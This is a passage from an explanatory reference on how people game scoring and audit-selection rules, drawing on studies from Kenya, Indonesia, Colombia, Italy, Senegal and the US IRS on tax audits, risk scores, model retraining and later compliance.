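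The simplest approach is to drop the features that are easiest to fake. Removing the easier half reduced the predicted error of a published income rule from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, the same step made the rule very slightly worse than the standard one, because it also removed useful information. Frankel and Kartik's advice to reduce the weight on such features, rather than drop them, would avoid this loss. Either way, an agency still needs some idea of which features are easy to fake.

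Guesses can supply part of that information. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, a rule fitted with the guessed costs achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of its improvement for intelligence.

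Retraining the standard rule worked less well than using the robust rule. In simulations with the Kenyan data, the standard rule did nearly as well as the robust one after about four rounds of retraining, then got worse again. The rule for intelligence eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained. An agency could stop retraining at the best point, but it would have to recognize that point, and each round would expose it to new errors.

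### Hiding a television from the census

Participants in Kenya knew they were in a study. A nationwide experiment in Indonesia tested how people responded to a real government scoring system, and almost nobody affected knew about the experiment.

In many poorer countries, the government cannot check household incomes because most people work informally. It instead uses a proxy-means test, which predicts a household's income from its housing and possessions, and gives benefits to households with low predicted incomes. Every few years, Indonesian officials go door to door asking about things like roofs, refrigerators and motorbikes. People know what the officials ask but not how the formula uses the answers. If families understood the formula fully, each extra dollar they spent would cost them about 15 cents in expected benefits, so they would have a good reason to own less or to underreport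 what they own.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, persuaded Indonesia's government to vary the questions in its 2015 census of 25 million households. In 16 randomly chosen provinces, officials asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the other 18 they asked about the number of rooms. A second random draw determined whether they asked about SIM cards or about modern toilets. None of these answers affected anyone's benefits, but families didn't know this. They also had reason to expect the questions again, since 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the previous census had reappeared in this one.

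Six months later, a separate national survey asked people everywhere about all four items. *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network for randomised trials, reports that television ownership as stated in the survey was 11% without the census question and 1.7 percentage points lower with it, a drop of about 15%. A year after that, the difference had disappeared. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no visible effect. The researchers suspect that people thought a television was the most likely to count against them.

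Banerjee and colleagues compared the answers with shops' sales data to find out whether families had given up televisions or only stopped mentioning them. Sales had not fallen in the provinces with the television question, and they estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from people not reporting televisions they owned. Phone companies' records likewise showed no fall in the number of SIM cards, though this estimate is less precise.

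Giving up a television would also have been gaming, as this reference uses the term, because a family without one is no poorer than before. But giving up a television means losing something useful, while keeping quiet about it takes little effort. People kept quiet, as the cost models predict. If a government made answers harder to falsify, for example by inspecting homes, more families might go without useful possessions. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because the government did not vary how it checked the answers.

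The government survey also had nothing to do with benefits, and the officials who run the benefits system cannot see who gave which answer. People apparently changed their answers to the survey because of what another part of the government had asked them. Governments typically fit proxy-means formulas to household survey data, so a scoring system may distort the data used to retrain it, even when the agency collects those data separately.

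The experiment provides less evidence about how many people lied in the census itself. Officials asked about televisions in only some provinces, so there are no census answers from the other provinces to compare. The 15% drop comes from a survey in which lying brought no benefit, and people may well have lied more when they believed money depended on their answers.

### Tax games and the drop after an audit

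In a laboratory tax game, players earn money, decide how much of it to declare, pay tax on that amount and face a chance of an audit. In some games, the odds of an audit are fixed. In others, they depend on what the player reports, as they do under the threshold rules in the theory of audits. A player who is audited under fixed, known odds learns nothing about the next round, but if the odds depend on reports, an audit may be a sign that the player's report looked suspicious.

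Andrea Lopez-Luzuriaga, Gabriela Mejía and Carlos Scartascini, of the Inter-American Development Bank, summarised this research at the Tax Policy Center's *16th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2026). They cite Kasper and Rablen (2023), who found that compliance fell after an audit when the chance of being audited was fixed, and rose when it depended on what people reported. In another study they cite, audits that ended in a fine raised compliance, but audits that found nothing wrong could lower it. If that also happens outside the laboratory, the harm from a classifier's false alarms goes beyond the expense of the audits, because some of the honest people it flags become less honest.

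Researchers call the drop in compliance after an audit the bomb-crater effect, named for soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Players may likewise think that another audit is unlikely soon. They may also be trying to win back the money they lost, or feel less obliged to pay.

Lopez-Luzuriaga and colleagues think the drop is mostly a statistical mistake. They analysed a game in which 410 students in Bogotá each played 40 rounds. Players had a 20% chance of being audited in each round, regardless of past behaviour, and paid a fine of four times the evaded tax if caught. The usual method compares rounds that follow an audit with all other rounds, adjusting for differences between players and between rounds. By this method, an audit reduced compliance by 2.8 percentage points.

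The "other rounds" can bias the estimate because they include players whose compliance an earlier audit had already changed. Suppose a first audit raises a player's compliance from 60% to 65% immediately and to 75% after a few rounds. In round 7, Ana, who was audited long ago, is at 75%. Luis, who was audited in round 6, is at 65%, and Marta, who has never been audited, is at 60%. Leaving aside the adjustments, the usual method compares Luis with the average of Ana and Marta, 67.5%, and gives an estimate that the audit lowered his compliance by 2.5 points. Comparing Luis only with Marta gives the correct estimate, a rise of 5 points.

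When the researchers added players' audit histories to the usual method, the drop shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They then used two methods that compare audited players only with players not yet audited. One showed a rise of 7 to 12 points over the five rounds after a first audit, and the other showed a rise of about 5 points that grew to about 15 over ten rounds. The gains came from players who had been evading at least half of their tax. Players who already complied showed no clear change, which counts against the idea that clean audits make honest people less honest.

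The tax researcher Brian Erard, who commented on the paper at the conference, accepted that the usual method was misleading but doubted the size of the rise. With a 20% chance of an audit in each round, only about 11% of players remain unaudited after ten rounds. The first method's comparison therefore depends on a shrinking group of unusually lucky people, who may have come to think audits are rare. The second method removes players from the comparison group once they are audited, but keeps players in the audited group when they are audited again. Over ten rounds, the audited group has about two further audits on average and the comparison group has none, so a gap of 15 points might be the effect of about three audits rather than one.

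Erard suggested a simpler comparison. The researchers could take everyone who had not been audited before a given round, split them by whether they were audited in that round, and follow both groups without removing anyone. Since later audits are random, both groups would have the same number of them on average. Until someone does this, the Bogotá data are good evidence against the drop but only weak evidence for a rise as large as 15 points.

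### Do people respond as the rational model predicts?

The researchers in Kenya describe their experiment as the first, to their knowledge, to test manipulation-aware rules on people who could game them. It also tests the rational model unusually directly, because they had used the earlier, single-reward weeks to predict the errors of the published rules.

The model predicted the robust rule's error closely ($4.02, against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated the standard rule's ($7.78, against $4.64). Publishing the standard rule raised its error by only about a fifth as much as the model predicted. People may have gamed the rule less than would have been profitable, or found three rewards at once harder to follow than one. The limits on payments may also have contributed, since the model assumes that each extra call or text earns more money, but nobody in the experiment could earn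 more than $10.

The model was better at ranking the published rules from best to worst, which matters more for choosing between them. But when Björkegren and colleagues removed the differences in gaming ability that technical skill didn't explain, the model's ranking was no better than one that assumed nobody responds. This supports Frankel and Kartik's argument that unequal gaming does more damage than gaming itself. However, the researchers had watched early results while deciding how much inequality in gaming ability to assume, so the test was not completely independent.

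People reacted less to losing money than to gaining it, although the model treats equal losses and gains the same. They were also bad at guessing rules they couldn't see. Björkegren and colleagues report that only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour under secret rules were in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4% under public rules. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the pattern suggests that secrecy protected the standard rule mainly because people guessed wrong. This protection would weaken as people learned what paid.

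The Bogotá players departed from the model in a different way. With a 20% chance of an audit and a fine of four times the evaded tax, players gain nothing on average by evading. As Erard pointed out, a player who cares only about the average should be indifferent, and anyone who dislikes risk should declare everything. Yet the compliance rate was only about 60%. A lasting reaction to an audit, in either direction, is also hard to explain, because every player had been told the odds would stay at 20%. Some may not have believed the odds until they were audited. If so, a tax agency can't assume that announcing an audit rate will deter people as much as the theory of audits implies.

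### Small stakes, little time and no advisers

None of these experiments let people choose between complying and pretending to comply. In Kenya, participants could make themselves look richer by calling more friends, but this did not make them richer. In Indonesia, a family could hide a television or do without one, and neither would change how poor it was. In Bogotá, players could declare more or less income but could not make a false declaration look true. The Kenya and Indonesia experiments therefore measure only gaming, while the Bogotá experiment measures only genuine change. To test directly whether a classifier can make complying more rewarding than pretending, an experiment would have to offer both options, such as bookkeeping and polishing documents, and then audit everyone to see which they chose.

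The sums of money were also small. Under the published rules in Kenya, participants earned less than $4 a week on average, and the students in Bogotá earned about $12 for the whole game. Dana, the electrician whose travel claim includes $9,000 of holidays, would have far more reason to study the rule. Even so, the experiments may not underestimate gaming, because making extra phone calls for money is harmless and legal, and a person who would happily do that might refuse to sign a false tax return.

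Participants in Kenya had only a week to respond to each rule. Indonesian families had longer, but the effect there faded within 18 months, perhaps because nobody had asked the question again. A tax score can stay in use for decades, long enough for people to share what they learn about it and for accountants and software companies to adapt.

Advisers may be the most important omission. The experiments measured what individuals could work out by themselves, but once one accountant finds an easy way to game a rule, hundreds of clients can use it. This could make faking easier for everyone, or only for people who can afford the accountant, which would make the ability to game the rules more unequal. Either way, the earlier measurements of how hard it is to fake would no longer apply, and the agency would have to run its experiment again.

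## Tax audits chosen by risk score: accuracy, drift and later compliance

Taxpayers have far more at stake than the participants in those experiments, and many have advisers and years to adapt. Tax agencies' records show how well a score finds evasion under these conditions and what people report after an audit. In a few cases an agency has exempted some taxpayers from audit at random, which gives researchers a comparison group.

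### How the IRS chooses returns now

The IRS still uses the DIF score more than half a century after introducing it, and keeps the formula secret. Of the field audits that its small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023, TIGTA reports that about 29% came from the score, although the share varies widely from year to year.

DIF relies on random audits, and their results come in slowly. *Refresh Rate Matters* (Anderson, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the random programme covers roughly 8,000 to 15,000 returns a year. Each year's sample takes three years to finish, and the IRS updates the models that depend on these audits only when a sample is complete. Brian Erard, commenting on this work, pointed out that the sample has fallen from 12,000 audits a year to 4,000. If electricians find a new way to hide income this year, the IRS will have no finished sample that includes it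 for at least three years.

Random audits also miss some evasion and error, and Erard notes that these undetected amounts make up more than half of the estimated US tax gap. In *Leave One Out Estimator for Auditor Detection of Underreported Tax* (2026), the IRS researchers Ishani Roy and Alex Turk try to correct for this. They fit a model to all the audits, then refit it many times, each time leaving out one auditor's cases. If the predicted adjustments drop sharply without an auditor's cases, that auditor probably finds more than others do. In one group of low-income returns, they estimate that the best auditors would find between 1.3 and 3.1 times the overall average, depending on how they define "best".

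Roy and Turk describe these figures as illustrative, and Erard objected that managers may give the most productive cases to certain auditors, that a single lucky case can put someone in the top group, and that some auditors may take aggressive positions that don't hold up. But what auditors miss affects any score trained on audits. If they often miss hidden cash sales, the formula will give too little weight to the signs of them, and people who evade tax that way will get low scores.

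The IRS has been adding newer models quickly. GAO counted 126 active AI projects there in June 2025, compared with the 10 the agency reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries in the inventory had no explanation of how the project would benefit the agency.

The model that picks issues on DIF-selected returns is trained on the returns themselves, so the IRS can update it without waiting for audits to finish. For tax year 2021, staff ran it about six times as new returns came in. IRS managers told TIGTA that human screeners often reached different conclusions about the same returns. Much of the model's expected benefit comes from saving labour. Replacing the screeners freed 14 people to carry out audits, which managers estimate could add about $26 million a year in assessments.

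This kind of model works less well when many people game it in the same way. It flags Dana's $14,000 travel claim because similar returns imply $5,000. If most electricians started adding $9,000 of holidays to their travel costs, the expected amount would rise and Dana's claim would no longer stand out. A score trained on audit results would eventually pick up the change, provided auditors found the holidays among the travel costs.

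The IRS also uses machine learning to look for unusual figures in the returns of large partnerships. For tax year 2021, it identified 1,617 potential large partnerships and selected 82 high-risk returns for audit, from partnerships averaging more than $10 billion in assets. The IRS launched the model without a pilot, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration could not assess the results because the audits had not closed. The IRS is also reviewing a sample of returns in which the model found no risk, which could reveal partnerships that have learned to avoid being flagged.

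Better scores are also of little use without auditors. The IRS research unit behind many of these models lost 63 employees who worked on AI between January and May 2025. One official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns because there might be no staff to do the audits.

### What a better ranking could gain in Italy

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues asked how much more evasion Italy's tax agency could find with the same number of audits. They used about 19 million returns from sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012 and the results of nearly 258,000 audits. The agency audits about 2% of these returns.

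Their model is a random forest that averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts returns into groups using features such as turnover, costs, trade and location. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the audited taxpayers and tested it on the rest. It explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion among the test returns, about twice as much as a standard linear regression, so its predictions for individual returns were often far off. But the average prediction for a group of returns with similar scores was close to what auditors had found, and an agency that picks thousands of cases can do well with accurate averages.

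The 10% of audits with the lowest predictions accounted for only 3.1% of all detected evasion. An audit costs the agency about €1,700, and the lowest-ranked 9% recovered less than that on average, so the agency would have done better to skip them. Four fifths of those audits recovered nothing.

It was harder to work out what the agency should have audited instead, because of selective labels. Battaglini and colleagues got around this by studying returns that an office had passed over for three years but audited in the fourth or fifth, the last two years in which Italy's agency can audit a return. These returns could have been audited earlier and their contents had not changed, so the later audit shows roughly what an earlier one would have found.

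| Change to the audits of the first three years | Detected evasion | Recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 10% with the lowest predictions | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Replace them with average later audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replace them with the later audits that have the highest predictions | +39% | +29% |

The replacement audits must bring in about 42% of the original total to offset the 3.1% loss and still raise the total by 39%. They make up a tenth of the audits, so each brings in about four times as much as an average early audit.

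The main concern is that the later audits may not be typical of the returns the agency passed over. Inspectors chose these audits too, perhaps because of tips or other information that the model lacks. If so, the highest-scoring returns among those never audited might contain less evasion, which would make the 39% figure too high. The researchers reply that an office would be unlikely to delay a promising case deliberately, because the business might close or go bankrupt first. They also found that early and later audits had similar results.

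Even so, the agency did eventually audit these returns, so the 39% gain comes partly from finding the evasion sooner. To sustain it every year, offices would have to find equally good cases among returns that now go unchecked. The estimate in the middle row of the table avoids most of this problem because it assumes that the replacements are only average. Its 6.5% gain comes almost entirely from dropping bad audits, which is the part the data support best.

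The amount recovered is also much smaller than the amount detected. The 39% gain in detected evasion is worth €175 million a year, but the 29% gain in recovered evasion is worth only €28 million. About 7% of audited taxpayers appeal and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time, and those who evaded more are less likely to pay. The researchers counted recovery as zero whenever a taxpayer appealed, didn't respond or paid only in part, so the true amount is probably higher. Even so, a model trained to find the largest evasion may select cases in which the state will never collect the money.

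All these figures measure accuracy on past data. If the agency had used the model, businesses with features that attracted audits might have changed what they reported, and the gain could have shrunk or grown.

### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of Senegal's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors usually have some discretion over which firms to audit, so the researchers also wanted to know whether the formula would reduce corruption.

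The inspectors chose audits better than the formula did. The tax administration was 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula selected. Those audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective, and using the formula did not reduce corruption. An earlier abstract of the same paper put the difference in detected evasion at 89%, and Brockmeyer and colleagues' 2026 replication package gives the revised figure of 47%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

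Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector might know, for example, that a restaurant reporting low turnover is full every evening, while the formula uses only the reported turnover. They also estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Inspectors may have put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen, which would make the formula look worse than it was, though an agency that adopted a score would face the same difficulty.

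These results are compatible with the Italian ones. The Italian model replaced only the least promising tenth of the inspectors' choices, so the selection still drew on what the inspectors knew. The model also had about 162,000 past audits to learn from, whereas Senegal had only recently digitised its records. An agency with little data would probably do better using a score to question its inspectors' weakest choices than using it to select half of all audits.

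### How often should an agency retrain?

A risk score gradually becomes less accurate as laws and habits change, a process known as drift. Anderson and colleagues tested how the IRS could best keep up with drift by replaying past random audits in a computer simulation. They first copied the sampled returns enough times to represent each year's whole population.

Several simulated agencies then chose returns to audit. Each had its own risk model and could have only a limited number of cases open at once. When an agency opened a case, it had to wait as long as the real audit had taken to see the result. The simulation avoids the selective-labels problem that made the Italian study difficult, because an auditor had already examined every return in it.

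The simulated agencies differed in how often they retrained their models and whether they used each audit result immediately or waited for the whole sample to finish. Some also picked a share of cases at random instead of by score, which computer scientists call exploration. Agencies did best when they retrained every month, used results immediately and chose some cases at random. According to Erard's summary, monthly retraining with 10% random selection improved the return on audits by 26% over the baseline.

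Waiting for complete samples made the simulated agency's model perform much worse. A model that the agency never updated did better than one that it updated with results three years late. The IRS's practice of waiting until each random sample is complete therefore seems harmful to performance, but complete samples also give unbiased estimates of compliance in the whole population. Anderson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether incomplete samples can do the same.

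Using audit results as soon as they arrive can bias a model, because some audits finish much sooner than others. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits that find nothing tend to close faster than those that lead to changes. A type of return that takes a long time to audit properly might therefore look more compliant in the early results than it is. The researchers were concerned that this might cause a model to focus too heavily on certain cases. Random selection improved every approach except the frozen model, which could not learn from the results.

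The best approach also depended on the circumstances. When a simulated agency was new and had little data, fast updates helped a great deal, but random selection made almost no difference because an untrained model picks cases almost at random anyway. In stable years, the approach mattered less overall, but random selection became more important. The choice of approach mattered most after a major change in the law, when all three parts of the best combination helped.

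The simulation combines changes in the law with changes in behaviour. A tax reform passed in 2017, for example, greatly increased the US standard deduction, which people can take instead of listing individual expenses. Many taxpayers then stopped listing expenses for honest reasons, and a model trained on earlier returns could have scored their returns wrongly. Anderson and colleagues count such reforms as a cause of drift, alongside new evasion schemes and changes in how well people understand the rules. The 26% gain does not show how much of the drift came from each cause.

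The taxpayers in the simulation also couldn't respond to the simulated agencies. If an agency began to target travel claims, the returns for later years would stay as people had originally filed them. The results are good evidence for frequent retraining when change comes from outside the system, but they don't address the theoretical problem of retraining that provokes new responses. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, such retraining eventually made a rule worse.

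Erard also doubted that the gain would be as large in practice. The simulation used one model for all returns, while the IRS ranks each class of return separately. It treated mail and in-person audits alike and assumed that any auditor could handle any case. Erard also wanted an account of the revenue lost immediately when a tenth of audits are random. With 4,000 random audits a year, a monthly update would add only about 330 results on average, spread over many types of taxpayer. Erard suggested reducing the earlier, larger samples to the same size and rerunning the simulation.

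### What people report after an audit

An audit chosen by risk score that recovers $5,000 may also lead the taxpayer to report honestly for years, or it may have no effect on later reporting. To measure that effect, researchers need to know what similar people would have reported without an audit. This is difficult because the agency deliberately audits people who differ from everyone else.

Norway's system lets researchers estimate how audits affect later tax reporting. The tax administration trained a model on about 15,000 random audits, then used a risk-score cut-off to select people for audit. People just above the cut-off are almost the same as those just below it, but are far more likely to be audited. If the two groups later report different amounts, the audits are the most likely reason. The method is less informative about people with very high scores, who may respond differently.

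In Finland, firms reported profits more than 10% higher for years after risk-based audits. This is a large effect if the audits caused it, but showing that they did depends on finding unaudited firms that would otherwise have developed in the same way. A growing firm might be audited because its figures had changed, then report higher profits only because it kept growing.

The IRS and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, have stronger evidence from a randomised experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Specific Indirect Effects of Audits*, Hertz, Sarzosa and colleagues (2026) studied self-employed people much like Dana, with large deductions for certain expenses. The IRS randomly put 10% of them in a holdout group that this audit programme could not select. It ranked the rest by a priority score and audited as many as its staff could handle.

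The lottery did not determine exactly who was audited. Some people in the holdout group had audits for other reasons, such as referrals, and many of those who could be selected never were. But the researchers could still work out the effect of an audit. Suppose that the IRS audits 5% of the selectable group and 1% of the holdout group, and that the selectable group later reports an average of $40 more tax per person. The additional 4 audits per 100 people must account for the whole difference, so each audit raises later tax by $40 ÷ 0.04 = $1,000. (This assumes that merely being in the selectable group changes nothing, which is reasonable if people don't know which group they are in.)

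Hertz and colleagues also compared people on either side of several cut-offs in the priority scores, using the same idea as in Norway. The table shows how much extra tax people who had been audited reported per year.

| Method | 2017 group | 2018 group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing audited with unaudited people | $1,785 | $1,824 |
| Using the random holdout | $727 | $1,140 |
| Comparing people near the cut-offs | $686 to $1,749 | $523 to $1,508 |

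For the 2017 group, the ordinary comparison gave an effect about two and a half times as large as the lottery did, even after adjusting for priority scores. Other studies without random assignment could easily overstate the effect in the same way. The lottery estimates are imprecise, with 95% margins of error of roughly $520 for 2017 and $720 for 2018. But the results from the different methods agree well enough to support the researchers' summary that an audit leads people to report about $1,000 more in tax each year for the first four years.

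The experiment also compared an older priority score, which adds up the expenses under examination, with a machine-learning score. In the 2018 group, the effect estimated from the lottery was $1,095 under the old score and $1,174 under the new one. The difference is far too small to show that either score is better at identifying people who will change their behaviour.

Audits may also affect people who hear about them. Zizhuo Chen (2026), in *Deterrence Spillovers through Social Networks*, studied a 2015 crackdown in New York City on "zappers", devices that restaurants use to hide sales. Afterwards, businesses in counties with more Facebook friendships with New Yorkers reported higher incomes relative to local wages. Physical distance from New York did not explain the pattern, and Chen found no similar effect for three other cities without a crackdown. The evidence is fairly weak, though,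 because the data included many businesses that would never use a zapper and covered only two years before the crackdown.

Cutting enforcement may lead fewer people to file. Baloria (2026), in *How do IRS staffing reductions impact individual income tax compliance?*, studied a fall of about 11% in IRS staff after a hiring freeze in December 2010. The number of federal returns fell by about 3% in states with their own income tax, relative to states without one. Staff losses were larger in the states with an income tax, but those states may also have differed in other ways. If people do stop filing when enforcement weakens, a risk score that ranks only filed returns will miss them, even if it is accurate for those who file.

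### Notices and mail audits

An automated notice costs much less than an audit, but it may have less influence on later behaviour. The IRS compares about 150 million returns a year with 4.8 billion forms from employers, banks and others. When a return doesn't match, a program estimates how much tax is at stake. After removing cases that aren't worth pursuing, the IRS selects cases starting with the largest estimates and sends most of the selected taxpayers a letter.

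Tom Hertz and Miguel Sarzosa (2026) studied letters about wages for tax years 2013 and 2014. Taxpayers just above a cut-off of 500 on the estimate were about 71 percentage points more likely to be selected than those just below. The two groups' total taxes moved in parallel before and after selection, in data that ran to 2019. Hertz and Sarzosa found no detectable effect overall or among people with the largest mismatches.

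Having to pay more after a letter may have led people to report more tax later. The quarter of people with the largest payments, averaging $947, later reported $538 more tax a year than the quarter with the smallest, averaging $144. But the payments were not randomly assigned, and people who owed more may have had faster-growing incomes.

There was likely no overall effect partly because many wage mismatches are mistakes. Boning, Goodman and Lin (2026) found that 92% of people who underreported wages had left out at least one W-2, the form on which a US employer reports wages. Most of the missing forms came from secondary jobs. About a quarter of these people would have owed less or received a larger refund if they had included the form, because their employer had already withheld more tax than was due on those wages. Someone who loses money by forgetting a form is not trying to evade tax,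 so the threat of being caught again is unlikely to make them report more accurately.

The letters are still worth sending, since the mismatch programme as a whole collected $4 billion in 2023, or $18 for every dollar it cost. But most of the difficulty is with income that has little or no reporting by anyone other than the taxpayer. According to IRS figures cited by the former tax inspector Ali Ekmen, the misreporting rate for this income is 55%, compared with 1% for income like wages, which employers report and withhold tax from.

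Audits by mail also have a mixed record. Compliance has sometimes fallen after them, possibly because a letter about a single deduction shows the taxpayer how little else the agency has checked. Another possible reason, suggested by the laboratory studies, is that an audit that finds nothing wrong can make people less compliant. An agency that evaluates its risk score by the money these audits recover will miss both effects.

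### Is the change genuine?

Suppose an audit finds that Dana claimed $9,000 of holidays as business travel. Dana pays the tax owed and claims only $5,000 for travel from then on. A model that uses only the travel line would count this as better compliance, even if Dana now claims the holidays under materials and repairs.

The effect of audits on self-employed Americans lasted at least four years, so they were not just being careful while they expected another one. But the duration doesn't show whether they became more compliant overall, because a trader who has learned which claims attract attention could also avoid them for years.

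Total tax is more informative. If Dana's combined tax rate is 30%, giving up the $9,000 claim adds $2,700 to the bill. Moving the whole amount to materials adds nothing, and moving $6,000 while giving up the other $3,000 adds $900. Hertz and colleagues measured total tax, so their figure of about $1,000 already accounts for any movement between lines. It would also be lower if people had made up for smaller deductions by hiding more cash.

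Because the IRS chose the holdout group at random, both groups should have had about the same true income and expenses on average. If audited people then report more tax than the holdout group, they must either be evading less or be paying more than they owe. This is good evidence of genuine change on average, but it doesn't rule out gaming by some people. An average gain of $1,000 could come from a few who stopped evading altogether and many who only rearranged their claims. Results for individual lines of the tax return would help show whether this happened, especially if claims rose on lines that the audits had not covered.

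After an unpleasant audit, an honest trader might stop claiming legitimate travel costs to avoid another, and so pay more tax than they owe. This would raise reported tax without improving compliance. Audits may also affect whether a business stays open. Battaglini and colleagues found that audited Italian taxpayers were more likely than unaudited ones to close their business in the three years after the audit, though the audits may not have been the cause.

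People can also respond in ways that don't appear on their tax returns. In 2021, Congress passed a law requiring payment apps to report more of what small businesses receive. Some businesses then moved customer payments to other channels, according to *Better Service, Better Data, Smarter Audits*, Rouse's summary of a research conference. The bank-to-bank service Zelle, for example, was outside the new rule. A score based on app records would then reflect less income for these businesses, even if they earned as much as before. Rouse adds that expanded reporting can also improve compliance.

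The IRS could test for genuine change more directly by auditing random samples of the holdout group and of people it had audited a few years earlier. If the previously audited people made fewer false claims and hid less income than the holdout group, the improvement would be real. If they had only given up legitimate deductions, auditors would find that they had overpaid. The audits would also show whether false claims had moved from the lines examined the first time to lines nobody had checked.

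## When taxpayers know the rule

Most tax agencies, like the IRS, keep their selection rules secret. They rely on what Di Gregorio and colleagues call "folk wisdom", the belief that secrecy discourages evasion by people who are hard to monitor. For tax years 1998 to 2017, Italy instead told most small businesses, before they filed, how much revenue they had to declare to be safe from one kind of audit.

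### Italy's Sector Studies

The system, called the Sector Studies, covered firms and self-employed people with revenue of up to about €5.2 million. By 2004 it covered around 4 million taxpayers, or 70% of Italian firms, according to *Taxpayers' Choices Under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008). In each line of business, analysts grouped firms with similar premises, staff and customers. They then used regression to estimate how much revenue typically went with each input, such as labour costs, equipment or floor space. A firm's predicted revenue was the sum of its reported inputs, each multiplied by its estimated weight.

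Each spring the tax agency released free software called Gerico. Business owners entered their figures and saw their predicted revenue before filing. If they declared at least that much, the agency could not audit them under the Sector Studies, although it could still audit them for other reasons.

If Dana, the electrician, worked in Italy, Gerico might predict revenue of €95,000 when she had planned to declare €90,000. She could declare another €5,000 from cash jobs she had meant to hide, which would be genuine change. She could instead report fewer inputs until the prediction fell to €90,000, which would be gaming.

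### Who declares low, who bunches and who relaxes

Di Gregorio and colleagues leave the inputs aside at first and model the choice of how much revenue to declare. A firm with true revenue *y* that declares *d* keeps, on average,

*y* − τ*d* − τγ*p*(*d*)(*y* − *d*) − *c*(*y* − *d*).

Here τ is the tax rate, γ is the multiple of the evaded tax that the firm pays if audited, and *p*(*d*) is the chance of an audit, which drops when *d* reaches the predicted revenue. The last term, *c*, is the cost of hiding revenue, including the effort of falsifying records and the worry. Each further euro costs more to hide than the one before.

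Suppose the tax rate is 30% and an audited firm pays twice the tax it evaded. The line is €50,000, and the chance of an audit is 14% below it and 5% at or above it. Hiding €4,000 costs a firm €216, and the cost rises with the square of the amount hidden. A firm that faces a 14% chance of an audit does best to hide €8,000, and one that faces a 5% chance does best to hide €10,000.

| True revenue | Declared revenue | Hidden revenue |
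|---|---|---|
| Under €8,000 | Nothing | All of it |
| €8,000 to €54,000 | True revenue minus €8,000 | €8,000 |
| €54,000 to €60,000 | €50,000 | €4,000 to €10,000 |
| Over €60,000 | True revenue minus €10,000 | €10,000 |

A firm with a true revenue of €52,000 could reach the line, but it would have to hide €6,000 less, and the lower audit risk isn't worth that much. At €54,000, reaching the line and staying below it are equally good. Firms between €54,000 and €60,000 bunch at the line. Larger firms can hide the full €10,000 and still clear it.

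Now suppose the office keeps the line secret, and all firms expect an audit chance of 9.5%, halfway between the two rates. Nearly all of them would hide €9,000. If the office then publishes the line, firms with revenue below €54,000 hide €1,000 less and firms with revenue above €60,000 hide €1,000 more. The bunching firms hide €7,000 on average if their revenues are evenly spread, which is €2,000 less than when the line was secret.

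Whether declared revenue rises overall depends on how many firms are in each group. If the line is at €50,000 and true revenues are spread evenly from zero to €100,000, publishing the line raises the average declaration by about €175. If revenues are spread evenly up to €200,000 instead, publishing it lowers the average by about €410, because most firms learn that they are safe. A separate prediction for each firm is useful because, with a single line, large firms would learn that they are safe and small firms could not reach it.

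### What the files show

Di Gregorio and colleagues had nearly 26.7 million Sector Studies files from 2007 to 2016, including every file for the first four years. Far more firms declared exactly their predicted revenue, or up to 1% more, than a smooth distribution would imply. The excess was 9.6 times the number of firms expected in that range.

The bunching came from what owners reported, not from changes in their work. Gerico came out months after the business year ended, so owners could not have adjusted their work to meet a threshold they had not yet seen. Bunching also did not increase in the years after the agency introduced a new prediction formula, as we would expect if owners were learning to anticipate the threshold.

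Bunching was also heavier in Italian provinces with more evasion. This held for nearly every measure of evasion the researchers compared across the 110 provinces, including unpaid value-added tax, buildings missing from the land register, and 620,000 anonymous reports from a website where people describe businesses that failed to give a receipt or otherwise dodged tax. Sectors that sell mainly to the public, whose customers rarely leave a paper trail, also had more bunching, and the self-employed bunched more than companies with stricter accounts. These are correlations, but they make it hard to treat a declaration at the line as a sign of honesty.

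From 2011 the government brought sectors, a few at a time, into a "reward regime". Firms qualified if they were at or above their line and kept several accounting ratios within normal ranges. They gained protection from further kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government promised to scrutinize the other firms more closely.

Firms moved towards the line from both sides, as the model predicts. Those that had declared too little raised their declarations, and some that had declared more than necessary lowered theirs. Declarations rose overall. Compared with sectors that had not yet joined, reported revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year and about 20% higher by the sixth. Reported profits, which determine the tax, were 16.2% higher on average over the six years.

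These effects are surprisingly large. The researchers estimate that the extra revenue bunching firms declared before the reform was only 1.1% of average revenue, so such bunching can hardly explain a 20% rise. The requirement to keep ratios normal may have contributed, or the sectors that joined early may have been growing faster anyway. Every sector in the sample had joined by 2016, the last year of data, so there are few untreated sectors for comparison in the later years. The sample also includes only firms that filed every year, and these were larger and more compliant than most. A second statistical method, designed for reforms introduced in stages, gave a similar pattern.

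### From a wider gap to disclosure itself

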